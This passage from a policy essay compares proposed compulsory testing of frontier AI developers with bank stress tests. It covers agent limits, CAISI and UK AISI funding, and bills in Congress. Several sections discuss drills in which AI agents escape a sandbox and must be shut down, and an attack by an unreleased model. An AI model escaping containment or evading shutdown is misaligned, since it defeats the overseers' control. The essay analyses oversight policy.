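100 ÷ (0.1 × 2) = 500 agents

If the company cuts its response time to 30 minutes, it can run 2,000 agents. If it responded at the speed OpenAI did in July, it could run about four. Faster shutdowns would then be worth money to the company, because it could use more agents.

The figure of one attack every ten hours is the weak point, because the authority would have to estimate it from uncertain tests of the model. The figure also counts all attacks equally, though a single agent that damages a hospital could do more harm than 100 that probe ordinary websites. The limit would work best for controlling the scale of an accident. If a model could cause a catastrophe with one successful attack, the authority would have to decide whether the company should connect it to outside networks at all.

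## Could a government impose such a test and keep it strict?

A limit on how many agents a company can run does little unless someone can enforce it. The Federal Reserve can legally demand banks' data and restrict their dividends, and its examiners work inside the largest banks. It funds itself, mostly from interest on the bonds it owns, so it doesn't need Congress to approve a budget every year. Banks also depend on the government to insure their depositors and on the Federal Reserve to lend to them in emergencies.

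The American and British AI testers have almost none of this.

| Source of power | Federal Reserve, over large banks | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By law | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Staff inside the firm | Resident examiners | No right to place any | No right to place any |
| Money | Its own income | $10m a year from Congress | About £66m a year from the government |
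| Penalty for a bad result | Limits on dividends and buybacks | None | None |
| What a firm loses by leaving | Insured deposits and emergency loans | No licence or guarantee | No licence or guarantee |

### Money, staff and independence

CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10m, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British figure comes from Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

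If CAISI spent its whole budget on the 400 drills a year in the illustrative test, it would have:

$10m ÷ 400 = $25,000 for each drill

A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give CAISI a basis in law and $20m a year, but he thinks it needs closer to $100m. That would allow $250,000 a drill. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agrees that CAISI could use more money. He told a House hearing, covered by FedScoop, that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies.

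Congress could also charge the developers, as the OCC charges the banks it supervises. Five developers paying $20m each would cover Obernolte's $100m, and a company with $5bn of revenue would be paying 0.4% of that revenue. Unlike a bond issuer choosing a credit rating agency, a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient tester if the law named only one.

Money would not make CAISI independent. A Federal Reserve governor's full term is 14 years, but in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days over his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

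The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more prominence and money, but it could also make unwelcome findings harder to publish. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, although the center's joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 came out the next month.

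CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them that June, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision. The US government can therefore test models and take them off the market, but it has no rule that connects a test result to a penalty.

### Who gets to see a model first?

In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use it. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

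Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. In Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a US official called it standing policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so either the policy had exceptions or US officials had already finished with Astra.

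Anthropic appeared to comply with the request, but it may also have had other reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes this as the company's own decision.

The White House reversed its position in October after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show it can still test at least OpenAI's newer models. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan says that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence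 of any outcome".

The British government could only lobby for what the US government could get by asking. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to give AISI a basis in law, which would help with models sold in Britain but would probably have done little about Mythos 5.1, which wasn't available there. The Federal Reserve has a similar limit, since it tests only UBS's American unit, not the whole Swiss bank. A compulsory test of American developers, including the models they use only internally, would probably need an American law.

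### The bills in Congress

In September three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a measure fairly close to a supervisory test. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the negotiators were considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release, and that companies could have challenged the decision there. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

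The bill that Hughes criticised, the FRONTIER Act, is more developed. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The duties grow with a developer's size, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* from Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that wants the bill redrafted. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer, with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

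That second judgement improves on an ordinary audit, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. But the developer would still choose and pay the assessor. The bill would also exempt assessment reports sent to the government from freedom-of-information requests (PolicyRisk, 2026), so the public might never see them.

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is an emergency order. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But if a company stopped its agents in only 15 of 20 drills, that would be a poor result and probably not an imminent catastrophe. The secretary could not use the order, and would be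 in the position of a Federal Reserve that could close a bank but not cut its dividend.

Other bills divide the work differently.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Department of Energy | No release without taking part; daily fines | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed assessors hired by the developer | Emergency order | In committee; sponsors split over a rewrite |
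| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following its recommendations | Introduced 10 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No tester | Order to slow or shut down a system after an incident | In committee |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to the bank model. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

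The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, which began in a test with an unreleased model. The Act covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The ordinary fine of up to $2m a day, or $14m a week, also looks small for companies like Anthropic, which has reportedly committed roughly $800m a week to computing that it can't cancel.

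### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough to control the agenda from January, but not to pass laws alone. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

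A veto seems likely. Trump has called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax", and in September he suggested that existing law was sufficient.

Bills that have not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must start again. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws in force, many of which the original would have blocked. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Republican votes would be harder to find without him. A larger budget for CAISI may be easiest to pass, since the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's CAISI bill and Trump's adviser supports more money.

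### What the developers want

On 30 November the heads of several AI companies called for limits within hours of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already argued in June that the government should be able to block models that fail mandatory safety tests, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. His new proposal has five parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
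- compulsory tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- a power to stop training or deployment if protections fall behind abilities

Anthropic plans to try the waiting period itself, but for 14 days instead of 90, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The shorter wait could be seen as hypocrisy or as the reason for wanting a law, because a company that waits 90 days alone gives its competitors a three-month lead.

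OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagrees and thinks developers already have strong reasons to go at a safe pace.

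Some politicians think Amodei's plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to it by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Capture, moats and liability

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance but companies making small custom models can't.

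This is a good objection to testing everybody, but a much weaker one to a test that starts at $5bn of revenue. The largest banks seem to have lost some market share in small-business lending because of the bank tests. But exempting small firms has risks too, as Silicon Valley Bank showed, and a small developer can release a dangerous model for anyone to download. A shortage of testers could also hurt a company that has just crossed the threshold and has to wait months for its first test.

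Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has a narrower complaint about Amodei's request for a limited exemption from competition law, which would let developers agree on safety standards. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging", or keeping competitors out. A test designed by a public authority would avoid most of this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

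OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating an agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. A competitor has more reason to find faults than a paid assessor does, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because the other company will be testing its models too.

The main alternative to testing is liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes. Nobody has to predict the harm or choose a pass mark, and the company, which knows its systems best, decides how to prevent it. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants civil liability, criminal penalties and a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would rather use existing law than write many new laws, though he thinks it would be difficult for courts to separate the model's faults from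 those of the company using it.

Liability works badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because the company can't lose more than it has. But liability and testing can support each other. Amodei would keep companies liable even if they had followed every safety rule. A published test failure could help a victim prove negligence, so developers would probably fight harder over publication than over the test itself.

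### How AI companies would contest a test

No American AI developer has faced a compulsory test with published results, so the banks' behaviour is the best guide to how developers would respond, though any forecast from it is inference. The developers' present enthusiasm for regulation is weak evidence of how they would treat a failing grade, because the banks' trade groups also said they supported stress tests when they sued over them.

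**Public comment.** An AI company could argue, as the banks did, that a test that automatically limits its business is a rule, so the authority must publish a draft for public comment. The argument would be about as strong as the banks' was, and a win would do more damage than a win for the banks, because the drills depend on surprise. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring public comment on the pass mark and scoring method while keeping the individual drills secret. The law would have to state this clearly, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

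One complaint about bank stress tests is that the results are poorly explained. Citigroup, for example, got one paragraph of public explanation in 2014. This complaint should be weaker for AI drills, because a company that fails one could get a log showing when the agents left the sandbox and when its staff reacted. It would be stronger against a judgement that a safety framework is inadequate, and strongest against an NSA review whose reasons might be classified.

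Developers would also find real mistakes, but they would have less reason to report those that made their models look safer. OpenAI had a reason to point out the badly configured router in AISI's Zero Energy network, which may have made its models look more dangerous.

The complaint that results are volatile would be stronger for AI companies than it was for banks, because the samples would be small. If a company stops 90% of escapes and needs 18 successes in 20 drills, it has about a 68% chance of passing, so it would fail roughly one round in three without becoming any less safe. The Federal Reserve's remedy of averaging two results would work badly here. Suppose a developer stops the agents in all 20 drills with its old model and in 16 with its new one. The average is 18, so the developer passes, although the system it is now running has failed. Running more drills in each round would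 work better but cost more.

The banks wanted the supervisor to disclose more. AI companies would mostly want it to disclose less, and protecting trade secrets is probably their best argument. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, and a small agency holding several companies' weights would be an obvious target. But the authority could test models on the developer's own computers, as bank examiners read documents inside the bank, and it would need only logs and lists of agents for the drills. Trade secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to hand over weights, but a weak reason not to publish whether a company passed or failed.

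AI companies could also argue that a strict test would help China, as Trump already argues about regulation in general. Banks could make only a milder version of this argument. Amodei proposes tightening export controls at the same time, so that American companies can go more slowly without falling behind. If that fails, the pressure to soften the test would be greatest for the company with the most capable model, because the government would least want to hold that company back.
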